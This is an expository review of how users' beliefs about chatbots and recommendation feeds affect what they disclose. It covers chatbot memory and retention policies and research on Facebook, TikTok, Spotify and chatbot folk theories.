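# How People's Beliefs About Chatbots Affect What They Reveal and How Easily They Are Influenced

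## Mental models, folk theories and what a chatbot stores

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones of 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI) run on large language models, or LLMs, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Everyone who uses a chatbot has some idea, usually rough, of what they are talking to. Researchers study these ideas because they may affect disclosure (what users reveal about themselves) and influence (how much a chatbot changes people's attitudes or choices relative to a comparison group).

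Suppose a woman who has just been diagnosed with epilepsy types her diagnosis and the name of her drug into a chatbot, and asks whether she has to tell her employer. Without thinking about it, she assumes that the conversation will be gone once she closes it, and that the chatbot means well because it writes kindly. She also assumes that it works for her, as a lawyer would, rather than for its operator, the company that runs it and sets its instructions.

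People hold beliefs about a chatbot's memory, intent and loyalty, and can hold any of these without the others. Beliefs about intent concern what the chatbot is trying to do, and whether it has aims or feelings at all. Crediting it with aims or feelings is called mind attribution. Beliefs about loyalty concern whose interests come first when the user's and the operator's differ. Intent and loyalty are easy to confuse, but a shop assistant, for example, can wish a customer well and still be on commission.

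### Two terms for a rough picture

A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system's parts and how they work, which the person uses to predict what the system will do. For example, someone might predict that if they delete a chat about their epilepsy, the next chat will contain nothing about it. A folk theory is a looser, often partial explanation of a technology that guides how a person uses it, pieced together from experience, hearsay and other products. Someone can believe that a chatbot is "basically a search engine that talks" without having any definite prediction about what happens to a diagnosis they type in. The distinction is vague in practice. Researchers tend to use "mental model" when they ask users to draw a system or predict its next move, and "folk theory" when they ask users to explain why something odd happened.

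People keep folk theories because they work well enough. The anthropologist Willett Kempton gave the classic example in the 1980s, based on interviews about home heating. Some people think a thermostat works like a tap, so that a higher setting makes the heat come faster. This is wrong for most home furnaces, which give out heat at one rate and shut off at the chosen temperature. But the theory also correctly implies that a high setting burns more fuel, and people who act on it stay warm and rarely see it contradicted.

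The parts of a folk theory can also contradict each other. The woman with epilepsy might believe both that the chatbot forgets her between conversations and that it has got to know her over the months. Each belief is useful at a different moment, and nothing forces her to compare them.

### Where the words go

Whether she is right that the chatbot forgets depends on which part of the product she means. The product is built on a trained model, a very large file of numbers that the company fixed during training. Those numbers do not change when she mentions epilepsy, so the model by itself keeps no record of what she typed. She cannot inspect the file or delete anything from it.

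The product places the operator's instructions before a user's first message and sends both to the model. These instructions may set the tone, rule out certain subjects or favour certain recommendations. Some operators publish theirs, but users do not normally see them during a chat and cannot delete them.

The next layer is the text of the current conversation. Each time she sends a message, the product sends the model the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and the new message, and the model produces a continuation. A reply can therefore mention her drug ten messages later, even though the model has retained nothing. In a very long conversation, the product may drop or condense the older parts. She can read this layer on her screen, except for any text the product adds without showing her.

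That description would have been adequate for an early chatbot. A memory feature adds another store, which carries facts about a user from one conversation to later ones. The product writes notes about the user and inserts the relevant ones as text at the start of later conversations, without changing the model.

What happens to an epilepsy diagnosis at this point differs a good deal between products:

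- ChatGPT has an older memory, which is a list of separate items, and a newer one, which is a continually updated summary. In OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late October 2026, the company warns that sensitive information can end up in either. Users can read and correct the summary, but it may omit details that the product can still use. An option labelled "Don't mention this again" cuts down future references and leaves the source where it was.
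- Claude's memory was on by default for personal plans in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It sorts notes into topics that users can read, edit and delete. Health is one of several sensitive subjects that it leaves out unless the user opts in, so by default the diagnosis would stay out while the manager's name might go in.
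- For Gemini, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), updated in October, allows the product to personalise replies with sensitive information from chats when Memory is on. Users can view, edit and delete a memory summary where they have one.
- Meta AI could save a detail either on request or automatically as of March 2026, with a "Memory updated" label under the message. Meta required an explicit request for certain topics. It also shared saved details across accounts that a user had linked in its Accounts Center.

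Retrieval from past chats is separate from saved notes. When a question seems to call for it, the product searches old conversations and copies the relevant material into the current one. On Claude's paid plans, these searches appear on screen with links to the original chats. ChatGPT may list sources under a reply, but OpenAI cautions that the list can omit some of what shaped the answer. If a user turns off ChatGPT's use of chat history, OpenAI schedules what it had derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but the chats themselves remain.

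### What deletion removes

The company behind a chatbot also keeps logs of conversations on its servers, separate from whatever the chatbot uses to produce a reply. Users see these logs as a chat history. Deleting a chat there feels final, but the retention rules in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* are more complicated.

| Product and date of the rules | The deleted chat | What memory drew from it | Longer storage |
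|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, October and November 2026 | Leaves the user's view at once; OpenAI schedules erasure within 30 days | A separately saved memory stays until the user deletes it too | Chats already stripped of identity, or needed for security or legal reasons |
| Claude, July and November 2026 | Leaves the history at once; Anthropic erases it from its storage systems within 30 days | Memory entries stay until the user deletes them | Up to two years for chats that automated systems flag as breaking the usage policy |
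| Gemini, October 2026 | Leaves the user's activity record | Google stops using the chat to personalise replies; instructions the user saved stay | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have read |

OpenAI keeps chats until the user deletes them. Google erases Gemini activity after 18 months by default, but users can change that to 3 months, 36 months or never.

Temporary modes shorten these periods but don't eliminate them. As of November 2026, OpenAI might keep a copy of a temporary ChatGPT chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google kept temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours, and human reviewers could still see some of them for safety reasons. In 2025, a court order in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI required the company to keep chats that users had deleted. That requirement ended on 26 September of that year.

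The remaining layer is later use for training, which people tend to confuse with memory when they talk of a chatbot "learning from you". Training happens afterwards, in bulk, and produces a new model that serves everybody. It does not give the woman a chatbot that has her epilepsy on record, although models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts while a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. It leaves out temporary chats unless the user saves them. Google trains on Gemini chats while its "Keep activity" setting is on. According to Meta's help page of March 2026, the company uses people's interactions with its AIs to improve them.

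In a 2025 policy change, Anthropic gave existing Claude users until 8 October to choose whether to allow training on their chats, and extended storage to five years for those who agreed (Anthropic, 2025). Under its July 2026 rules, deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but the data remain in training runs already under way and in finished models, where users cannot see or delete them.

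Even a patient reader of these documents can come away with a wrong belief, because two OpenAI pages about the same feature disagree. ChatGPT users in the United States can connect their medical records, and in the help page *Health in ChatGPT*, updated at the end of November 2026, OpenAI promises not to train on the synced records or use them to target ads. Conversations that refer to the records can still create memories, and OpenAI may train on those conversations if the user's general training setting allows it. On the product page, however, OpenAI says it won't train on these conversations, whatever the setting. The help page is the safer guide because it is recent and more detailed, but someone who had read only the product page would be mistaken because of what OpenAI told them.

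### Agents connected to a user's accounts

A personal agent, a chatbot that also acts through the user's accounts, can get information the user never typed. An agent with access to the woman's email could find the diagnosis in a letter from the clinic. ChatGPT's memory can already use connected apps such as Gmail. Disconnecting the app stops future access but does not remove conversations that used its contents.

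Meta launched an agent called Muse in the United States in September 2026. It runs on a dedicated virtual machine, an isolated computer in Meta's cloud that also stores the user's data and login credentials. According to Meta (2026), the agent can use passwords without seeing them, and users can inspect a full record of its actions and tell it to "forget" specific things. Meta also says it does not pass conversations to its advertising systems. However, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Meta can use people's queries by default, though users can switch this off. In September, Meta was still working on a version that the company could not access.

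Google's agent, Tasks in Gemini, stores data in more places. As of October 2026, it could use a remote browser, which keeps the cookies that hold a user's website logins, and a remote computer, which saves files about the user's tasks that may include sensitive details. Users can delete both kinds of data in the task settings, but turning off "Keep activity" or deleting the activity record does not delete either. The agent may also share personal information with outside companies to finish a task, and deleting Google's copy does not remove theirs.

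### What the documents can settle

Beliefs about a chatbot's memory can therefore be checked, provided one names the product, the layer and the date. Beliefs about its loyalty are harder to check, though some of the relevant facts are public. In October 2026 Google stated that it did not use Gemini chats to show ads and would announce any change, while Meta's March page described using people's interests, including how they interact with ads, to personalise Meta AI. But loyalty also depends on the operator's instructions, which users usually cannot read, and users cannot tell from a promise about advertising data whether a recommendation favours a partner.

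Beliefs about a chatbot's intent are even harder to judge. Researchers can examine what an operator told a chatbot to do and what it then did. But philosophers disagree about whether an LLM has intentions or good will in any fuller sense, so calling a user's belief about this "false" assumes an answer.

### False, correlated and causal

Discussions of chatbot users often fail to distinguish three claims that need different evidence: that a belief is false, that it is correlated with a behaviour, and that it causes that behaviour.

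Whether a belief about a chatbot's memory is false can depend on how it is worded. "The chatbot forgets what I tell it" is true of the model. It is also true of Claude's saved memories when the information is a diagnosis, because they leave diagnoses out unless the user changes the default. But it is false of the stored log, which is kept for at least a while. A survey that always marks the statement wrong may count respondents as mistaken when they have only interpreted it differently.

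Suppose next that a survey finds more disclosure about health among people who think chatbots forget. This correlation could arise because the belief leads people to disclose more. But people who have already disclosed a lot may adopt the belief because it is comforting, or a relaxed attitude to privacy may cause both.

To show that beliefs about what a chatbot stores cause people to reveal more or less, researchers have to change those beliefs and keep everything else the same. They usually run an experiment in which they tell randomly chosen users that the chatbot keeps nothing and tell the others that it keeps everything, check that the message changed what users believed, and compare what the two groups reveal. But users may also see a chatbot that promises to forget as kinder or more firmly on their side, and they could reveal more for that reason instead.

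A false belief may have no effect on what people disclose, and true beliefs can also lead them to disclose things. The woman might learn that her deleted chat can stay on a server for another 30 days and still type the same question tomorrow, because she needs to know about her job. Correcting a false belief changes what people do only if the belief was affecting their behavior, and counting how many users hold it can't show whether it was.

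## What users believed about social media feeds and recommendations

Facebook's News Feed, the stream of friends' posts that users see when they open the site, does not show every post. An algorithm (here, a set of automatic rules) chooses some posts and orders them, and users have to visit a friend's own page to see the rest. Years before chatbots were common, researchers found that many people believed the feed showed every post. They corrected this belief and asked those people months later what they now did differently.

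### Forty Facebook users and the posts they missed

*I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of 40 people from in and around Champaign, Illinois, recruited to roughly match the US population in gender, age, race and socioeconomic status. To find out who knew that Facebook filtered their feed, the researchers asked each person whether a public post by a hypothetical friend called Sarah would appear in it. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) expected it to, because they believed that Facebook showed them everything. When these people missed a post, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

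Most of the other 15 had worked out for themselves that there was a filter. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more posts from some friends than from others, and seven reasoned that there was too much material to show it all. Only three had learned of the filter from other people or the news. Those who knew about it visited the site about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the rest. All seven people who ran a Facebook page or group knew, probably because Facebook tells page managers how many people each post has reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no difference to whether people knew. People who used the feed's settings were more likely to know, though some may have started using the settings because they knew.

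The researchers then showed participants a tool they had built, FeedVis, which listed everything a participant's friends had posted over up to a week next to the posts Facebook had actually shown. Fifteen of the 25 who had not known about the filter were very surprised, and eleven found they had been wrong about particular people. Seven of these had assumed that certain friends never posted. A few thought a friend had left Facebook, and others had concluded that a friend was hiding posts from them. "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person," said one participant about someone whose posts Facebook had probably been filtering out.

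Someone who doesn't know about the filter is likely to explain a friend's apparent silence by something about the friend. Not knowing how the software worked had therefore led people to false beliefs about their friends.

Nineteen participants were dissatisfied or even angry when they saw the missing posts. Their anger often faded as they looked more closely. Many of the hidden posts were things like birthday greetings between other people, and 21 participants came to appreciate the filter by the end of the session. When the researchers let them rearrange the results, participants moved 17% of the posts between "shown" and "hidden". They were much less happy with how Facebook had ranked their friends, and moved 43% of those friends to a different category.

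Two to six months later the researchers emailed everyone, and 30 people replied. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. In the paper's discussion, the researchers credit knowledge of the algorithm with raising satisfaction, which these answers don't establish. They report that 83% had changed their behaviour, but they also mention nine people who reported no change in usage, which would make it 70%. Thirteen had started using the feed's settings, mostly to sort posts by time. Ten now dealt with their friends differently. Some had become choosier about clicking "like", because it would affect what they saw later, while others liked more posts to keep seeing a friend's updates. Three people used Facebook less, including one who had quit. Overall, the researchers found that people used Facebook more actively and felt more in control.

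The study had no control group and relied on participants' own reports of what they did. Participants who had already known about the filter reported much the same changes as those who had just found out, so learning that it existed can't be the whole explanation. FeedVis also showed both groups which friends and posts they were missing, and spending an hour or more examining one's own feed with a researcher might change anyone's habits for a while.

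### Ten theories of one feed

As participants explored FeedVis, they explained aloud why they thought some posts got through and others didn't. Eslami, Karahalios, Sandvig and colleagues sorted explanations of this kind into ten folk theories in a 2016 paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it*. An article about the study, Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious*, listed all ten. They include:

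- Personal Engagement: the more you interact with someone, the more you see of them.
- Global Popularity: a post with many likes and comments reaches more people.
- Format: the type of post matters. One user was sure that plain text travelled further than anything with a photo or video attached.
- Control Panel: your own settings, and the things you have hidden before, decide what you get.
- Eye of Providence: Facebook sees everything and nobody can know how. One man took the liberal posts in his feed as a sign that Facebook had worked out his politics.
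- Randomness: Facebook shows an arbitrary share of each friend's posts.

The other four theories were about similarity between users, new friendships, original photos, and how often a friend posts. The researchers could not judge whether these theories were right, because Facebook did not publish how the feed worked and several theories could be partly true at once.

FeedVis showed only the results of the rules, not the rules themselves. The researchers call visible hints of this kind "seams". The hints were enough for people to form theories quickly and make plans based on them. But when the researchers asked how they would get more or less of something into their feeds, participants used only two of the theories, Personal Engagement and Control Panel, and eight of the 40 could think of no way to do it. One woman who wanted to see a story by her cousin said she would gladly do whatever Facebook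 required if someone would tell her what it was.

Only two of the ten theories played a part in users' plans for controlling the feed, and both gave users something to do. A person who believes that the feed is random, or that Facebook sees everything, has no obvious next step. A survey that only counted beliefs would not have distinguished those two theories from the other eight.

### Where the theories come from

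In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues studied how people arrive at such ideas. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25, recruited around a Midwestern university, about whichever of Facebook, Instagram or Twitter they posted to most. The researcher noted every factor that the participant thought might decide who saw their posts, wrote these factors on cards, and asked the participant to arrange them into a picture of how the platform worked. The researcher then added cards with factors from earlier research and let the participant revise the picture.

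Nearly all participants (89%) drew on their own experience of the platform. An exchange student from Singapore saw no more of her American friends on Instagram than of her friends at home, and decided that location didn't matter. Another participant noticed a button for rejecting a type of content, and inferred that Facebook analysed the content of posts. Half of the participants combined such observations with things they had heard elsewhere. One had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected the feed, and became convinced when a boyfriend, who had got the idea from Reddit, confirmed it.

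DeVito and colleagues describe the process as a loop. A person has a goal, such as looking polished or avoiding arguments with relatives. They combine scraps of information that seem relevant into a theory, post accordingly, and treat the response as more information. As with Kempton's thermostats, the theory only has to work well enough. A student from India came to believe that hashtags were the main factor in who saw an Instagram post, started using more of them, and got more attention from the intended audience. Even if hashtags are only a minor factor, the student couldn't have learned that from this experience.

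The researchers judged 60.7% of these theories to be malleable and 28.6% rigid, and could not classify the rest. One participant, who claimed to understand 10 to 20 percent of how Facebook's feed worked, tripled the number of factors in the picture after seeing the new cards. People with rigid theories tended to rely on their own observations, with little input from anyone else. The sample was small, though, and some participants may have changed their theories out of politeness, because handing someone a card marked "location" hints that location might matter, even after the researcher has said that there are no wrong answers.

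People also theorise about systems that nobody has built. In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one that an algorithm would order by relevance. According to *Algorithms ruin everything* (DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, 2017), the report was false, but it set off a protest under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. The researchers collected 102,827 English-language tweets from the protest, coded about 10,000 by hand and trained software to classify the rest. Only about a fifth of the tweets contained a theory of what the algorithm would do. Around seven in ten of those were vague predictions that it would somehow ruin things, end the timeline as people knew it, or turn Twitter into Facebook. The rest named a principle of selection, such as popularity, relevance to the user, or what Twitter wanted people to see.

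People who tweeted a more specific theory also tended to make a more specific complaint. The researchers suggest that folk theories frame how people react to a change. That may be true, but because the theory and the complaint appear in the same tweet, we can't tell whether either produced the other. Someone who relies on Twitter for live sports, for example, may have thought harder about both.

### Assistants, observers and "little buddies"

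The theories so far are mostly about how feeds work. People also have views on what a feed is for and who benefits from it, and French and Hancock (2017) studied these in *What's the Folk Theory?* by asking for metaphors. They ran three surveys about Facebook's News Feed and Twitter, with 3,375, 1,547 and 1,597 respondents. Using factor analysis, a statistical technique which groups answers that tend to go together, they found four underlying theories: the rational assistant, the unwanted observer, the transparent platform and the corporate black box.

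A feed that users see as an assistant can collect exactly the same data as one they see as an observer. The difference is whether they think the data is collected for their benefit, which is close to a belief about a chatbot's loyalty. Someone could switch from one metaphor to the other without learning anything new about how posts are ranked. The surveys show that such attitudes fall into patterns across large samples, but the metaphor someone gives on a questionnaire may not guide them when they scroll.

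Some users picture the system as a being. *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify* (Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues, 2020) draws on 30 interviews and four focus groups with another 22 people, all users of the music service in Costa Rica. Spotify relies on a recommender system, software that suggests items based on people's past choices. When the researchers asked the focus groups to draw how it worked, some drew a figure with eyes, hands and a smile. People called it a "little buddy" or *un muñequito*, a little toy figure, and thought it found music they would like by watching them. Others saw Spotify as a machine that gives good results if you train it properly, so they also chose songs as a way of instructing it. Some people held both theories. The researchers deliberately recruited heavy users, so people who put on a playlist now and then may have no such theory.

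On TikTok, the sense of being known was stronger. The app opens on the For You page, a stream of videos that an algorithm picks for each user, mostly from strangers. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 students in California for *The Algorithmic Crystal*, and many felt that the algorithm had learned who they were. One said that it showed her things "from the corners of my mind". The students liked it best when it reflected many sides of them at once. They also wanted to correct its picture of them where it was wrong, and believed they could do so through what they watched and engaged with. The interviewers asked what the algorithm would be like if it were a person, so some of the personification came from them. Siles and colleagues' drawings are better evidence that users personify algorithms, because participants were asked only to draw how Spotify worked.

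Nadia Karizat and colleagues interviewed 15 American TikTok users for *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (2021). These users believed that the algorithm recognised certain identities and suppressed content connected with race, body size, disability, class, LGBTQ identity or political causes. The researchers called this the "identity strainer" theory. Some users tried to push back by changing how they used the app.

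In two other studies, users felt both recognized and insulted by their feeds. *For You, or For "You"?* (2021) reports interviews with 16 LGBTQ+ users, who found that TikTok's For You page sometimes affirmed their identity and sometimes violated it. They had developed their own ways of responding. *We're not all construction workers* (2024) draws on interviews with 19 Latinx users and a survey of 59. These users deliberately used TikTok's features to build feeds that reflected them well, but stereotypes and violent videos kept appearing.

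In these interviews, users said they chose what to watch and engage with partly to influence the algorithm. This evidence is self-reported, and the studies didn't compare these users with similar users who held a different theory about the algorithm. The interviews also can't establish whether TikTok suppresses anyone.

Jenna Burrell and colleagues (2019) studied tweets that mentioned "Twitter's algorithm" and found largely separate complaints about bias and control. Some users thought that Twitter gave attention to certain groups at the expense of others. Some felt that the algorithm was controlling them, or wanted more control over it.

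### When the platform changes

A user's theory of how a feed works may become useless within a few months, because companies change their algorithms often and rarely announce it. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, followed 25 LGBTQ+ users for seven weeks to see how they coped with these changes. A wrong guess about who would see a post could have serious consequences for them, for example if they were out to their friends but not to their family. Each week they did a different task, such as drawing how a post reaches its audience or writing a letter to a social media chief executive, and DeVito interviewed all of them at the end.

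All 25 knew that algorithms were at work, compared with 15 out of 40 in the Facebook study, but the samples are too different to establish a trend. However, in *Oscillation Between Resist and to Not?*, a study of the Chinese video app Douyin, Lin (2025) says that more and more users are aware of such filtering.

DeVito sorted the participants' thinking into four levels of complexity:

| Level | What the user thinks | Example |
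|---|---|---|
| Basic awareness | Some automatic system does something | "Internet magic" |
| Causal powers | The system has a particular effect | It picks what appears in my feed |
| Mechanistic fragments | It weighs several factors | It looks at likes, timing and how close we are |
| Mechanistic ordering | It applies the factors in a certain order or by rank | It narrows the pool to close friends, then ranks by my past comments |

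People at the two lower levels made small adjustments when something changed, such as tightening a privacy setting or trying another type of post, and these often failed. People at the two upper levels tried to work out or influence the algorithm itself. One thought the platform grouped similar users together, so they rearranged their own network to avoid being classed with influencers. Another recruited nine friends to test whether using Facebook's "love" reaction on a source's posts led Facebook to show more posts from that source than using "like" did. They split into groups, kept charts and concluded that it did.

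Whether people tried to adapt to a change depended on what DeVito calls "platform spirit", a user's idea of what a platform is and what it is for. If the change seemed to fit that idea, people tried to adapt, even when they found it annoying. If it didn't, they usually left, or posted much less if they couldn't leave. One participant left Tumblr after it banned adult content, because they had been there mainly to explore sexuality with others. A few who were strongly attached to a platform stayed and fought the change. One believed Facebook had begun to favour a user's closest contacts, and responded by looking up neglected friends and liking many of their old posts.

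In this group, people's ideas about how the platform worked affected how they adapted, and their ideas about its purpose affected whether they tried to adapt at all. The group was small, and DeVito recruited it mainly through Facebook advertisements. People who care more about a platform may both learn more about it and try harder to stay. Still, the finding is a reason to ask chatbot users what they think the product is for as well as how they think it works.

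### What carries over to chatbots

None of these studies involved chatbots, so any comparison depends on how the products differ. Some of the findings should transfer easily. Feed users based their theories partly on other products. One Spotify user assumed that Spotify's recommendations followed the same logic as Netflix's, and Facebook page managers applied what they had seen in their page statistics to their personal feeds. People new to chatbots can similarly draw on their experience of search engines and messaging apps.

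They may also read too much into buttons. The Facebook user who took a button as evidence of how the algorithm worked reasoned sensibly, but the same reasoning could mislead the woman with epilepsy. A delete button suggests that pressing it removes everything, which it often doesn't. If she believes that the chatbot forgets her, and it never brings up her diagnosis, she will see nothing on her screen that shows she is wrong. Feed users could find a missing post by visiting a friend's page, but she has no comparable way to see what the company keeps after she deletes a chat.

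A feed selects posts without showing or explaining the selection, and most of the participants couldn't see that anything was missing until researchers built FeedVis. A chatbot, by contrast, will usually answer if someone asks what it remembers or who runs it. DeVito and colleagues distinguish between what people observe on a platform and what they hear elsewhere. A chatbot's answer fits badly into either category, because the product generates it but it reads like something a knowledgeable friend might say. The answer can also be wrong, because the model normally can't inspect the operator's storage systems. A chatbot user could get a complete but mistaken theory from a single confident reply, when a feed user might take months to form one. A correct answer would be just as quick, so being able to ask might make people's beliefs more accurate or less.

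A chatbot also addresses the user. The Spotify users imagined the buddy themselves, but a chatbot replies to what someone has just typed, using "I" and "you", so the user needs much less imagination to feel that somebody is there. This could change whom users misjudge. When posts went missing on Facebook, people drew false conclusions about their friends. A private chat involves no friends, so a user who gets a curt or forgetful reply may decide that the chatbot is annoyed or has lost interest.

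Chatbot users also differ from social media users in what they reveal and to whom. The people in DeVito's studies were posting for other people, and their theories were largely about which friends or relatives would see their posts. A chatbot user types sensitive details to the system itself, usually with no other person in view. People's caution on Facebook is therefore a poor guide to their caution with a chatbot. Someone who would never post about epilepsy where an aunt might read it could find a chatbot attractive because relatives wouldn't normally see the conversation.

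Finally, the students who wanted TikTok's algorithm to understand them correctly could only influence it indirectly, by watching some videos and skipping others. A chatbot user who wants the same can write "I have epilepsy, so don't suggest night shifts". If people want chatbots to understand them as much as those students wanted TikTok to, they have a reason to disclose personal information even without mistaken beliefs about chatbot memory.

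## How people picture chatbots

For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 chatbot users in July and August 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and had no memory feature. All but one used ChatGPT, and the other used Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The researchers asked each person to draw what happens between sending a message and getting a reply, and to explain the drawing aloud. They sorted 18 of the 19 answers into three types.

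### Magic, searcher or parrot

Four people drew little more than a message going in and an answer coming out. One called the part in between "some kinds of magic I don't know". Someone with this picture has no particular reason to expect a reply to be right or wrong, or to expect their own words to be kept or passed on.

Eight people saw ChatGPT as a "super searcher". They thought it picked out the keywords in a question, looked them up on the internet or in a database drawn from it, and combined what it found. One imagined rules that matched keywords to entries, and another assumed people helped produce the replies. If the woman with epilepsy thought this way and asked about telling her employer, she would expect the answer to come from a real page on employment law and to be as current as that page.

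The remaining six described a "stochastic parrot", a phrase from critics of LLMs ("stochastic" means involving chance). In this picture, a single trained model writes the reply word by word, based on the question and the words it has already produced. The answer isn't taken from a page on employment law, so it could be fluent but wrong, and the same question could get a different answer tomorrow. All six had technical backgrounds, but so did three of the people who held the other two, less detailed pictures.

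The parrot picture was the closest to how ChatGPT normally worked in 2023. But the searcher picture did fit one of the eight, the Bing user, because Bing's chatbot searched the web. Many chatbots have since gained web search, so the searcher picture, mostly mistaken at the time of the interviews, is now often partly true.

The researchers also asked participants what they thought happened to their messages. Eight thought the company used them to judge the chatbot's replies, so that the system would give more answers like the ones people had liked. These participants therefore had no reason to expect their own details to reappear, and one could not see how a zip code in her question could be useful in a later reply. Ten others thought their messages became training data. Eight of these believed the data improved a model that everyone used, so one person's words might appear in another person's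 reply. The other two believed ChatGPT was training a personal model for each of them, and one was reluctant to share her account in case somebody else's messages spoiled it.

Only three of the 19 participants mentioned the risk that a model might repeat their words to other people before the interviewers brought it up. All three held the training-data picture, and two had already become more careful because of the risk. One hesitated to have ChatGPT review her short stories, and the other pasted in an unpublished paper a sentence or so at a time. The other seven people with the same picture hadn't mentioned the risk. When the interviewers explained it to the other 16 participants, four were surprised and more worried, but most were not, often because they felt they had typed nothing sensitive. People may need a picture in which a leak is possible to become cautious in this way, but having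 one clearly isn't enough.

### Who else is in the picture

These drawings were mostly about the machine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 people in the United States about the companies behind it. Each participant went through the steps of booking a New York hotel with both Google's Gemini and ChatGPT, using invented personal details, and then drew where the information went. Gemini looked for rooms through Google Hotels, and ChatGPT used an add-on from the travel company Expedia. The researchers found four pictures:

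| Picture | What the chatbot does with a user's details | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | Collects them, exchanges data with its parent company and handles the booking | 4 people | 0 |
| Medium | Passes them to the parent company, which deals with the hotel service | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | Gives them to the parent company directly, because the two are the same thing | 4 | 0 |
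| Agent | Sends them straight to the hotel service; the parent company doesn't appear | 9 | 21 |

People with different pictures of Gemini differed in whether they extended their opinion of Google to it. One man with the key-player picture trusted Google's rules on personal data more than Gemini's, and guessed that his details were in a safer database than Gemini's. People with the representation picture did not distinguish between the two. One refused to give Gemini payment details because of Google's record on privacy, while another was fairly relaxed about doing so because she already knew Google.

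Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, and only five had any about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues were surprised, since people usually trust a service more when one company runs all of it. They suggest that participants worried less about ChatGPT because they had a simpler picture of it. Participants could tell from the Expedia logo in ChatGPT where their details were going, but most did not notice the Google Hotels icon in Gemini.

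The study's table of participants gives a reason to doubt this explanation. Of the nine people who held the agent picture of both products, eight were worried about Gemini but only three about ChatGPT. They pictured the data flow the same way for both, so that picture can't account for the difference. Google's reputation might explain it, or the booking process might, since Gemini appeared to complete the booking itself while ChatGPT gave the user a link to finish on Expedia.

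Wang and colleagues consider all four pictures incomplete or inaccurate. The agent picture, which all 21 participants had of ChatGPT, leaves out the operator. Someone with this picture may think carefully about whether to trust Expedia but never ask what information OpenAI keeps.

### Terms, trial and comparison

In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) held focus groups with laypeople and found that participants' folk theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, what characteristics it has, and what users expect from it. People built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", trying chatbots out, and comparing them with familiar objects. The theories then shaped how people used chatbots.

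Each route can mislead a sensible person. The term "machine learning" may suggest that the model is learning about you as you type. Through trial, one of the two people in Zhang and colleagues' study who believed in a personal model had noticed that ChatGPT's replies got much better during a conversation. She was right, but the improvement probably came from the growing text of the conversation rather than from training. Comparison misled some people about a privacy setting. Six of the 19 participants expected to be able to keep a single conversation out of training, much as a browser's incognito window keeps one session out of its history, but at the time the setting applied to the whole account.

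The words people use for chatbots also affect how they treat the sources a chatbot gives. For *Where Information Comes From*, CNTI, a news and technology research organisation, interviewed people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. They had no vocabulary for what chatbots do, so they used words for human activities, such as "thinking" and "reading". Many then assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, so its answer must match them. They took the links as proof of accuracy and seldom clicked on them. One American explained that there was no need to check an answer because the links made it possible to do so.

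An Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library". The comparison makes a chatbot seem neutral, and several people used chatbots to avoid the bias of the news media. However, the models learn partly from those media. Only one interviewee wondered how much each source influenced an answer.

Wrong answers did little to change these views. Well over half of CNTI's interviewees remembered getting inaccurate information from a chatbot, but they kept using it and patiently corrected it. They checked an answer when it clashed with what they already thought or when a lot depended on it, most often by asking a second chatbot. This is a weak check because two chatbots can make the same mistake.

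### Pictures made on request

Interview participants may form a belief about a chatbot only because someone asks for one. After drawing ChatGPT as a black box, one of Zhang and colleagues' participants said, "I mean, I never thought about that before." If she formed her belief during the interview, it can't have affected what she typed in the months before. Interviewers can also suggest ideas to participants. Wang and colleagues asked participants to draw the parties involved and the data passing between them, which assumes that people think of a chatbot in those terms.

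A person may picture chatbots in more than one way. In Wang and colleagues' study, 12 of the 21 participants drew different pictures for Gemini and ChatGPT in a single session. *Welcome to the Brave New World*, which reports two national surveys in the United States, found that people also defined AI differently in work settings than in daily life. These surveys were about AI in general, but they suggest that it is risky to label someone a "searcher" based on one conversation.

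The counts in the interview studies are a poor guide to how common each picture is. Both samples were small and left out newcomers, because the interviewers wanted people with some experience. One person who passed Zhang and colleagues' screening withdrew because they didn't want to share sensitive data, and others who confide a lot in chatbots may have stayed away for the same reason. The products also changed quickly. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in the middle of Wang and colleagues' research, and by the time they submitted their paper, neither chatbot would ask for payment details anymore.

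Studies are also difficult to compare. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies that tried to elicit people's mental models of AI systems. Some were about whether people understood a specific product, and others were about what people thought AI was in general. Their methods depended more on the type of system and the habits of the researchers' field than on any theory of what a mental model is.

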